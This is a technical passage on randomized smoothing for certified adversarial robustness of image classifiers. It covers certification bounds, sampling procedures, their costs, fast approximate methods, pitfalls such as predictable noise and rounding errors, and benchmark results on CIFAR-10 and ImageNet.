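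A larger certificate therefore requires more information about f than its vote shares at one point. Delattre and colleagues use a limit on how quickly the base classifier's scores can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. This limit rules out the proof's worst case, a half-space classifier, which switches abruptly between classes at its boundary. They argue that the assumption is reasonable for networks trained on noisy images, whose scores tend to change gradually near their inputs. The assumption makes the theorem less general, since computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable and estimates can be very loose.

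### How the bound improved on earlier ones

The proofs by Lecuyer's and Li's groups both limit how much f's answers on the two clouds can differ, and then determine how large that difference must be to change the winner. They differ from the later proof in how they measure the difference, and each measure loses some information.

Lecuyer and colleagues used the definition of differential privacy, which limits the change in the probability of every possible event with a multiplying factor e^β and a small added term. In the notation used here, their radius is the largest value of

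σβ / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^β) / (pA − e^(2β) pB) ) )

over all β between 0 and 1 for which pA is greater than e^(2β) pB. The standard privacy result for Gaussian noise that they relied on holds only for β up to 1. As a consequence, their radius cannot exceed about 0.57σ, even when every noisy copy gets the same label.

Li and colleagues measured the difference with the Rényi divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions with an adjustable order α. Between the two clouds it equals αd²/(2σ²), and running both clouds through f cannot increase it. They then worked out the smallest divergence at which the most likely class can change. Their radius is the largest value, over all α above 1, of

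σ · √( −(2/α) · ln( 1 − pA − pB + 2M ) ),  M = ( (pA^(1−α) + pB^(1−α)) / 2 )^(1/(1−α))

With σ = 0.25 and pB = 1 − pA, the three formulas give these radii:

| Share of the vote, pA | Lecuyer and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

At pA = 0.99, the tight bound is about four times the first certificate and 20% larger than the second. The classifier, noise and votes are the same in every column, so the differences come entirely from the proofs.

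The weakness did not lie in differential privacy as such. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) returns to it with a newer definition, which describes privacy by how well a statistical test can tell the two clouds apart. That is the question the Neyman–Pearson lemma answers, so nothing is lost. The newer definition also covers defenses that process an image in several noisy steps, where each step may depend on the results of the previous ones. If the steps use noise levels σ₁ to σₖ, the certified radius is the same as for a single step whose noise level σ satisfies

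1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ²

Two steps with noise of 0.354 each count as one step with noise of 0.25. A defense can adapt to its input as it runs without reducing the certified radius.

### Why the quality of attacks does not matter

The radius R depends on the noise level and on how often f returns each class when noise is added to a single input. The proof doesn't use gradients, a loss function or an attack, so the earlier disputes over averaging, loss functions and gradients don't affect R. An evaluator could compute it even for a program that has no gradients.

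*RRISE* (2026) emphasizes that the conclusion covers every perturbation in the ball, whatever its source. It therefore holds even against an attacker who knows the weights of f and the noise level σ, has unlimited computing time, and can average over any number of draws. With infinitely many draws, expectation over transformation (EOT) would reveal g exactly to the attacker. But g is a fixed function that gives the same answer throughout the ball, so the attacker would still find no perturbation there that changes it. A real system must still draw noise for its vote that the attacker cannot predict.

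Averaging still matters in attacks on smoothed classifiers. Salman and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 models of Cohen's group by averaging f's class scores over m noisy copies at each step and raising the loss of that average. With m = 1, the attack was weaker than ordinary projected gradient descent (PGD) against the base classifier, but it became stronger as m increased, up to about 128. They also found that it was crucial to average the scores before computing the loss. An earlier, ineffective attack by Cohen's group had averaged the losses of the individual copies, which amounts to looking for an image that fools f under noise. Sitawarin's group later reported a similar advantage for averaging scores first when they attacked random transformations.

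For a heuristic defense, a discovery like this could have meant that the true robustness was close to zero. Here, the certified accuracy was a lower bound that stayed the same, and the improved attack narrowed the gap by bringing the accuracy under attack closer to it.

Real systems take a finite vote and abstain when it is too close. Just inside the certified radius, an attacker may be able to push the correct class down to a bare majority. In the example, the bound at a distance of 0.58 is 50.3%, which a vote over 10,000 copies could not reliably distinguish from a tie. The system would therefore often abstain even though g is still right. If an evaluator counts abstentions as errors, accuracy under attack can fall below the certified figure without contradicting the theorem. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the winner keeps a clear lead. In the example with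 two classes, requiring at least 60% of the vote would reduce the radius from 0.58 to 0.52.

### What the theorem does not prove

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier f can still have adversarial examples very close to x. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, almost all noisy copies lie at a distance of about 14 from the original, so f could mislabel x and every image within a distance of 1 without measurably changing pA. A model that is certified with noise and then run without it therefore has no guarantee.

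The certificate guarantees only the majority answer over many noisy copies, so it also does not protect a system that answers from a single noisy copy. In the example, such a system is wrong on 1% of queries before any attack. An attack at a distance of 0.5 could raise that to 37%, and one near the edge of the certified ball could raise it to almost half.

The theorem also does not involve the true label, so a classifier that labels every image "dog" has pA = 1 and an infinite radius at every input.

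The theorem turns accuracy under random noise into robustness against deliberate attacks, but whether the certified radius is large enough to be useful depends on how the network was trained. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) explains that the guarantee is formally valid for any base classifier, but that the predictions of a network trained only on clean images can vary widely under noise, which sharply reduces certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to noisy images being so far from clean ones that normal training includes nothing like them. When Lecuyer and colleagues left the noise out of training, certified accuracy fell almost to zero.

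The guarantee is for the ℓ2 norm. It also implies a guarantee for the ℓ∞ norm, because a change of at most s to each of n values has an ℓ2 norm of at most s√n, but the implied limit is small. A radius of 0.58 on a CIFAR-10 image covers every change of up to 2.7 levels per value, while attacks on heuristic defenses are usually allowed 8. On a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius gives a limit of less than half a level. Certifying 8 levels on CIFAR-10 in this way at σ = 0.25 would require a base classifier that mislabels at most about two noisy copies in a trillion.

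## Estimating the certificate by sampling

A working system can only estimate pA, the winning class's share of the vote, from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so its certificate has a small probability of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues designed two sampling procedures. CERTIFY returns a class and a radius, while PREDICT returns only a class. Either may abstain.

### How CERTIFY works

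CERTIFY first classifies a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and takes the most frequent class as its guess for c_A. It then draws a much larger number n of fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts the votes for the guessed class. The two samples must be separate because the guessed class may lead in the first sample partly by chance, so reusing those votes would tend to overestimate its probability.

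Let k be the number of votes for the guessed class in the large sample. CERTIFY converts k into a Clopper–Pearson bound, a standard lower confidence limit for a proportion. The bound is the value p that solves

P( Binomial(n, p) ≥ k ) = α

For any share below the lower bound p, the probability of k or more votes is less than α. The bound exceeds the true share pA in at most a fraction α of runs, whatever pA is. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001. If p is above one half, CERTIFY returns the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

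A wrong guess in the first step does not invalidate the result. A class other than the true winner has at most half of the vote, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. Otherwise, CERTIFY abstains.

Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that 99% of the copies agree. If pA were exactly 0.99, the radius would be 0.58. With 100,000 copies, the lower bound on pA is 0.989 and the certified radius is 0.57, which is almost as large. With 1,000 copies, the bound is 0.976 and the radius is 0.49. With 100 copies, the bound is 0.911 and the radius is 0.34.

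The failure probability α comes from the randomness of the noise that CERTIFY draws. At α = 0.001, a run over 50,000 images should produce at most about 50 radii that are too large. Even when a radius is too large, there may be no adversarial example within it. The 0.001 bound applies to one run per image. If someone ran CERTIFY 100 times on the same image and kept the largest radius, the probability that it is too large could be up to almost 10%.

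### The largest radius that n votes can certify

The best possible outcome is that all n copies get the same label. The probability of this is pⁿ, so the Clopper–Pearson bound solves pⁿ = α, which gives p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can ever return is therefore

R_max = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

For α = 0.001, the values are as follows:

| Noisy copies, n | Bound on pA if all agree | Largest radius | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 |
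|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

This ceiling applies even to a classifier that gives the same answer everywhere, whose true radius is infinite. It is also why certified accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' plots declines gradually and then drops abruptly to zero.

More sampling raises the ceiling on the certified radius very slowly. Cohen and colleagues say a radius of 4σ requires roughly 100,000 copies, but the exact formula gives about 218,000. A radius of 5σ requires 24 million. The confidence level matters much less. With 100,000 copies, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

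By the same formula, some certificates need too many samples to be practical. To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8 levels on a CIFAR-10 image through the ℓ2 guarantee at σ = 0.25, CERTIFY would need about four trillion noisy copies, all classified with the same label. At the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10, this would take about 19 years per image.

### PREDICT and forced abstention

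Predicting a label takes far fewer noisy samples than certifying a radius. PREDICT classifies n noisy copies of the input, takes the two most frequent classes, and tests whether the difference in their counts could plausibly have arisen by chance if both classes were equally likely. If the p-value is at most α, PREDICT returns the more frequent class. Otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

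If g is constant within R of a certified image, then PREDICT, run on any perturbed version in that ball, returns the certified class or abstains, except with probability α. A deployed system usually receives an image without knowing whether anyone has altered it. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes the standard procedure, which is to certify the received image. If the certified radius is at least as large as the biggest perturbation the attacker can make, then the unaltered original lies inside the ball and g gives it the same label. But this requires running CERTIFY on every query.

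An attacker just inside the certified radius may still force PREDICT to abstain, and the table shows how this depends on n. Cohen and colleagues measured the abstention rates on ordinary ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001. The other columns follow from the test and the smoothing bound if there are two classes. The last column also requires that pA = 0.99 on the original image and that f is the worst case in the proof.

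| Noisy copies, n | Share the leader needs | Abstention on clean images | Distance at which an attacker could force abstention half of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 12% | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 4% | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 1% | 0.57 |

The certified radius of g in this example is 0.58. More votes narrow the zone in which an attacker can force abstention, but no finite number of votes removes it. Forced abstention may be harmless if a person then looks at the image, but serious if the system has to act at once.

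PREDICT's error probability also applies to each query separately. When two classes are nearly tied and PREDICT samples 100 noisy copies, the wrong class gets the required 67 votes about once in 2,300 queries. An attacker who submitted the same image 1,000 times would have about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong label. A smaller α reduces this chance but makes PREDICT abstain more often.

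### What certification costs

On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. *RRISE* calculates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. With 100 copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image and had an accuracy of 65%.

Certification is still slow on faster hardware, partly because researchers now certify larger networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that standard smoothing takes 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image on an A100 processor. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 691 seconds on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer that cannot process many copies in parallel.

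The number of copies can vary by image without weakening the guarantee if the statistical method allows for early stopping. In the same set of measurements, a sequential method by Václav Voráček reduced the time from 9.8 seconds to 1.2 on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 on ImageNet, with almost the same certified accuracy as standard smoothing. Three methods from 2026 replace most or all of the sampling for each image, which changes what the certificate means.

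### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Laplace-bridged smoothing runs the network once on the unaltered image and approximates everything before the last layer with a linear function. A linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian, so the method can directly calculate an approximate distribution of the class scores. It converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. It then draws 100,000 samples, counts how often the leading class has the highest probability, and applies a Clopper–Pearson bound and the usual radius formula. Sampling takes little compute because each sample is a short list of class probabilities, not an image the network has to classify.

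The time per image fell from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On the Raspberry Pi it fell from 691 to 1.4 seconds, a factor of 494.

The confidence bound covers the error from drawing a finite number of Dirichlet samples, but not the errors from replacing the network with a linear approximation and converting the Gaussian class scores into a Dirichlet distribution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* proves a bound on the conversion error when the class scores vary little, but this theoretical bound contains an unspecified constant and does not cover the linear approximation. The certified radius does not account for either approximation error.

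The published results suggest that the total error is large. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, direct sampling certified the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0 and for none at radius 1. With Laplace-bridged smoothing, the figures were 85.4% and 75.2%. A radius of 1 at this noise level requires the correct class to have about 98% of the vote. If both methods used the same network, as the description of the training implies, then for most images the approximation gives the correct class a large majority that it does not have in the actual vote, and the resulting certificates do not hold for the real network's votes under noise.

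The smoothing theorem does not apply to the approximation, because its proof compares the votes of one fixed base classifier at two points, whereas this method builds a new linear approximation around every input. The method is faster, but it does not produce the same certificate.

### RRISE

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the vote from the original image. The researchers first classify 10,000 noisy copies of every training image and use the vote shares as training targets. Afterward, one pass through the surrogate gives an estimate q(x) of the winning share. Because the estimate may be too high, they compare it with sampled lower bounds on a held-out set of images and choose a single safety margin s that is large enough for most of them. The certified radius is

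R(x) = σ · Φ⁻¹( q(x) − s )

Choosing s by conformal calibration guarantees that, for a new random image, q(x) − s is a lower bound on pA with at least a chosen probability.

On four sets of small images, the share of images that *RRISE* classified correctly with a positive radius was at most 0.84 percentage points below the share achieved by sampling 10,000 copies of each image. The method requires a lot of computation for preparation, so it uses less in total than fixed-size sampling only after 50,000 to 100,000 queries. Its total computation matches that of methods that already adapt the number of copies to the image at about 200,000 queries.

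The main comparison used a failure level of 25% for both methods, whereas the usual level is 0.1%. Even the strictest level tested, 1%, is ten times the usual one.

A bigger limitation is that the calibration assumes new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out images, and adversarial examples do not. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes the input without noise, so it may have adversarial examples of its own. When the guarantee holds for an unaltered image, g's prediction stays the same throughout the ball around it, but the surrogate's may change. *RRISE* can quickly estimate how robust g is on ordinary images, but if a system returns the surrogate's label for an attacked image, that label has no certificate.

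### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* uses a fast proxy test to decide whether to trust a prediction, and it extends the guarantee to attacked inputs. The simplest proxy adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's score for the label exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, the researchers run the full sampling certificate on 200 to 500 unlabeled images. A false approval occurs when the proxy approves an image whose predicted label an attack could change, so any image that fails the full certificate counts as a possible false approval. The researchers choose the lowest threshold that keeps such approvals rare enough.

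An attacker could also use the perturbation to make the proxy's approval more likely. The smoothing bound limits this effect, since the proxy makes its decision on a noisy copy. To keep false approvals below a share τ under perturbations of size r, the calibration has to keep them below

Φ( Φ⁻¹(τ) − r/σ )

on unaltered images. With τ = 5% and σ = 0.5, the stricter level is 2.7% for r = 0.14 and 0.4% for r = 0.5. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which no threshold can meet with fewer than about 1,200 calibration images. This is probably why there is no result for the standard version at that radius.

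On ImageNet with r = 0.14, full sampling certified 70% of predictions and the proxy approved 56%. The sampling certificate took 1,950 network evaluations and the proxy took one. Finding the label by majority vote took another 50 evaluations in both cases, so the total fell from 2,000 to 51. The gap in approvals widens at larger radii. At r = 0.5, full sampling certified 55% and the proxy approved 29%. Another version runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects a prediction. At r = 0.14, it approved at least as many predictions as sampling alone, but reduced the number of evaluations only by a factor of 2.4.

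### A guarantee for each input and a guarantee on average

CERTIFY's 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. For any image, including an unusual one, at most one run in a thousand returns a radius that is too large. More samples or a smaller α can make errors on that image as rare as one likes.

The guarantees of *RRISE* and the proxy certificate are averages over a random choice of image. An overall error rate of 5% could therefore mean a 50% rate in one of ten equally common classes if the other nine had no errors. The rate can also be higher among approved predictions. If a proxy approves 56% of inputs and false approvals may make up 5% of all inputs, up to 9% of its approvals may be false. The measured rate in the ImageNet test at r = 0.14 was lower, with false approvals making up 2.3% of all inputs.

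An average guarantee suits an audit of a large data set or a filter that decides which inputs deserve the full procedure. It is much weaker against an attacker who can choose which images to submit, because the attacker can look for the kinds of image on which the method fails. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explicitly excludes this attacker and warns that the error rate may exceed the limit after the distribution of inputs changes.

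### Noise that the attacker cannot predict

The sampling guarantees hold only if the system draws its noise independently of the perturbation. If an attacker knows the draws z₁, …, zₙ in advance, the system is a vote among n known functions f(x + zᵢ), and the attacker can look for a perturbation that defeats that vote. The smoothing theorem covers the average over all possible noise, and the confidence level covers a perturbation chosen without knowledge of the sample, so neither covers a perturbation tailored to known draws. The fixed-seed version of smoothing that Lucas and colleagues tested therefore has no certificate against an attacker who knows the seed.

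The system does not need a permanent secret. Drawing new noise for every query is enough, as long as the attacker cannot predict it.

An evaluator has more freedom than a deployed system to reuse noise. Voráček and Hein (2022) point out in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* that one set of 100,000 noise draws can serve for a whole test set. Each certificate keeps its own failure probability, although failures on different images are no longer independent. Reusing the draws is safe when nobody chose the test images based on them.

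They also point out that the certificate assumes f's output does not depend on earlier queries, which is easy to overlook. A program that returned one class for its first million calls and another afterward could obtain a certificate and then violate it.

### Faulty or tampered random numbers

The theorem also assumes that the noise is Gaussian. If the actual noise has another distribution, CERTIFY measures the vote under the wrong noise, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the resulting radius. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested whether an attacker could exploit this by modifying the random number generator of a widely used software library so that the noise was lopsided or had the wrong proportion of small and large values.

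In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest modification overstated the radius by more than half for 28% of the images on which the original and modified systems agreed about the class. The largest overstatement was by a factor of 81. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies, no reported radius can exceed 0.80, so the correct radius in that case was below 0.01. The modifications hardly changed the system's accuracy, so a user who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed them. A modified generator can also understate the radius, which makes the system abstain or waste computation.

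Standard checks may miss such changes. The US standards agency NIST publishes a set of tests for random number generators used in cryptography. The two subtlest modifications began to fail the relevant tests noticeably only on sequences of more than 100,000 bits, while NIST's recommended minimum for those tests is 100 bits. A test of whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution caught most of the remaining cases but missed one.

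Dahiya and colleagues recommend running several tests, with enough samples, on the distribution that the application actually uses. They also recommend treating the code that shapes the noise as security-critical. Continuous testing is impractical because the NIST tests take hours. The attack requires access to the victim's software or hardware, which is a strong assumption but has a precedent in the backdoor that the US National Security Agency placed in a standard random number generator, which a major cryptography library then used by default.

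### Rounding errors

The proof assumes exact numbers, but computers store most numbers with limited precision. The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of an image and those of a slightly perturbed image. When a computer adds noise to a pixel and rounds the sum, some results are possible for one starting value and impossible for another. The difference is tiny for a single pixel but accumulates over an image. Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image can be changed, by at most 2 levels in any pixel value, so that at most about 2 in 10 million of its noisy copies could also be copies of the changed image.

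A classifier designed to detect these traces can obtain false certificates. In a one-dimensional example, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although the class changed at a distance of about 0.8. Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier that received a certificate of radius 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though they all had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They worry that a company could use such a design to deceive a certification agency.

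Their repair rounds every noisy image to a fixed grid of pixel values and treats the rounding as part of the base classifier. A program can then draw the rounded noisy values directly from their exact probabilities, using only random integers. This procedure gave the correct certified radius of 0.6 in the one-dimensional example.

For ordinary networks, the repair hardly changed the results. On 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% with the standard procedure and 60.0% with the repaired one. The extra time was negligible only when the evaluator reused one set of noise for all images. With new noise for each image, the time rose from 9.8 to 31.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 8.7 to 129 seconds on ImageNet with 10,000 copies. This slowdown affects a deployed system that must draw new noise for every query, though Voráček and Hein regard it as a matter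 of implementation.

Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples just inside the radii computed by several kinds of certification method. For linear classifiers, whose exact radius is known, some violations were as small as the 13th decimal place. Against randomized smoothing on MNIST, they report success rates of up to 21%, far above the 0.1% failure probability. Rounding may not be the only cause of the 21% figure, because the confidence bound usually leaves a margin much wider than a rounding error.

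Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a reliable fix. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier for which a margin of 0.1 was too small. They recommend computing the radius with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, and reporting the lower end of the resulting range. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate from as much as 50% to zero.

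## Benchmark measurements of accuracy and certified radius

The smoothing theorem does not promise that a classifier will be accurate or that its certified radii will be large. Researchers measure both by running CERTIFY on test images. The standard score is certified accuracy at a given radius, and abstentions count as failures. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| ℓ2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
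|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The classifier's certified radius was below 0.5 for about a quarter of the images it labeled correctly.

The third row corrects an apparent misprint in Cohen and colleagues' summary, which lists σ = 0.5 and a standard accuracy of 57% for radius 2.0. At that noise level, 100,000 noisy copies cannot certify a radius above about 1.9. Later papers attribute the 19% certified accuracy to the model with σ = 1.0.

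### Why more noise raises the radius and lowers accuracy

A radius r can be certified only if the base classifier assigns the correct class to at least a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies. For r = 0.5, this share is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. More noise lowers the required share, but it also hides more of the image, so the base classifier mislabels more of the copies.

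Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, list the results for each noise level separately. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet for networks trained on noisy images:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 | r = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
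| 1.0 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 26.0% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

The zeros reflect the ceiling of 3.81σ on what 100,000 votes can certify, not successful attacks.

Each noise level σ has the highest certified accuracy over a different range of radii. Summary tables usually give the result for the best σ at each radius, so their rows can come from different models, but a system has to use one model. For example, the model that certifies 12% of images at radius 3.0 certifies only 38% at radius 0.5, where the low-noise model certifies 49%.

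### Training the base classifier

The simplest way to improve the smoothed classifier's vote is to train the base classifier on images with added Gaussian noise, usually at the same σ used for smoothing. In 2019, Salman's group extended this with SmoothAdv, which searches during training for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier, then trains the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed images.

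Other methods change the training objective. MACER maximizes an estimate of the certified radius directly. Consistency regularization penalizes the network for giving different answers to different noisy copies of an image. CAT-RS applies different losses to easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues compared their certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25:

| Training method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
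|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 32.4% |
| MACER | 78.7% | 68.3% | 55.9% | 40.8% |
| SmoothAdv | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 47.5% |
| Consistency | 75.8% | 67.4% | 57.5% | 46.0% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 48.2% |

SmoothAdv gains 15 percentage points at radius 0.75 and loses 8 at radius 0. All the specialized methods similarly raise the correct class's share of the vote on images that the network already classifies well under noise, but do worse than plain Gaussian training on images where that share is small.

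Additional training data can improve both certified and standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 57.6% to 63.4% and its standard accuracy from 75.6% to 80.1%.

### Denoising before classification

All of these methods require a network trained to classify noisy images. Denoised smoothing (Salman et al., 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f. A bad denoiser lowers the winning class's share of the vote and therefore the radius, but it cannot make the certificate false. The first version certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, partly because its custom denoisers were weak.

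Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with an existing diffusion model. A diffusion model expects an image scaled by √α with noise of variance 1 − α, whereas smoothing adds noise of variance σ² to an unscaled image. To match the two, they choose the diffusion time at which

σ² = (1 − α) / α

and multiply the noisy image by √α. (Here σ refers to the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, so they halve the resulting radius to express it on the usual scale of 0 to 1.) The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in one step, and an existing classifier labels it. CERTIFY repeats this for 10,000 noisy copies.

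On 1,000 ImageNet images, the system certified 71.1% at radius 0.5, with a standard accuracy of 82.8%. The best earlier result at that radius was 57%. The classifier without any defense is 88.6% accurate, so smoothing at this noise level cost about six points of standard accuracy. The advantage disappeared at larger radii:

| ℓ2 radius | Diffusion denoising | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 57.0% |
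| 1.0 | 54.3% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 23.4% |

DiffPure uses the same kind of denoiser, but it classifies a single purified copy and has no certificate. Carlini and colleagues take a vote over many copies, which lets them apply the theorem.

They also found that classifiers recognize images more often after a single denoising step than after the usual step-by-step process, even though the one-step images are blurry and look less realistic. The step-by-step process adds fresh noise as it goes, which destroys information about the original image, and the model fills the gaps with invented details. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) likewise found that extra random denoising steps lowered standard accuracy on ImageNet.

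Adding fresh noise during denoising seems to do more harm than taking many steps. When Carlini and colleagues used an 18-step denoising procedure without fresh noise, one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with noise of σ = 1.0 rose from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, that procedure runs the diffusion model 35 times for each noisy copy, which requires a lot of computation because certification needs thousands of copies.

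Diffusion models also denoise better because they train on many noise levels. In a test at σ = 0.5, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 60.1% accurate on images cleaned by a denoiser trained only at that level, and 72.3% accurate when the denoiser had trained on the full range of noise levels.

Some of the improvement came from training the classifiers on much larger data sets. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a large collection of photographs and 55.7% with one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 63.8%, removing most of the difference.

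Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give a formula that explains why fine-tuning helps. If the true noise is σε and the model estimates it as σε̂, the denoised image is

x̂ = x + σ(ε − ε̂)

The error grows with σ, and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore draw random noise during training, change it by one gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, and fine-tune the classifier on the denoised result. The noise at test time is still Gaussian, so the certificate is unaffected.

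On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 59% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64%, and at radius 3.0 from 22% to 29%. But the test used only 100 images, so each figure has a standard error of four to five points. The improvement at any one radius could be due to chance, although the method was ahead at all six radii tested.

Denoising can reduce performance more in tasks other than classification. *Beyond Classification* (Belousov, Pulfer et al., 2025) applied it to DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, with separate output layers for four tasks. With strong noise, the smallest version's classification accuracy fell from 94.9% to 80.6%, its score for outlining objects from 79.3 to 61.3, and its image retrieval score from 84.5 to 62.0. The largest version's error in estimating depth rose by 57%. These results use single denoised copies, so voting or averaging over several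 might recover some of the loss. Weak noise barely reduced performance but gave little protection. One attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2% despite the denoising.

### Noise that varies with the input

The noise level σ that gives the largest certified radius differs from image to image, so choosing σ separately for each image should increase the certified radii. However, the proof compares the votes at the original and perturbed images under the same σ, so it no longer applies if a small perturbation can change the system's choice of σ.

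Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that it is enough for σ to be constant near the image. Suppose that the chosen σ stays the same within a distance R_σ and that the classifier smoothed with that σ has a certified radius of R_c. Inside the smaller of the two balls, the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier, so the certified radius is

R = min(R_σ, R_c)

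To obtain R_σ, they also smooth the selection. One network classifies copies of the image, made with a fixed level of noise, into choices of σ instead of object classes. CERTIFY gives the radius within which the chosen σ cannot change. A second smoothed classifier then labels the image using that σ. Each certificate has a failure probability of at most 0.0005, so the probability that either fails is at most 0.001, even if the failures are correlated. They also formalized their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step.

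Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing regions of the input space as queries arrived, which made each answer depend on previous queries. Another method, Multiscale, uses the largest noise level at which it can certify an image, though a smaller level might give a larger radius. The certified accuracies on ImageNet were as follows:

| Method | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
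|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, σ = 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains over Multiscale of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the relative gains were 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0.

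Dual smoothing did not beat the best fixed noise level at any radius in the ImageNet table, even though its classifier had been fine-tuned and the fixed-noise classifiers had not. Its advantage is that one system covers a wide range of radii. Compared with fixed σ = 0.5, its certified accuracy is 0.4 to 4.4 points lower at radii up to 1.5, but it certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0. Someone who needs protection only up to a known radius would do better with a fixed σ. Dual smoothing is also slower, taking 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies, compared with 14.1 for standard smoothing.

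### Certified and empirical accuracy compared

The main alternative to smoothing limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, so that a change of length d in the input moves the vector of class scores by at most L·d. The gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2·L·d, so the label is safe within an ℓ2 radius of

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

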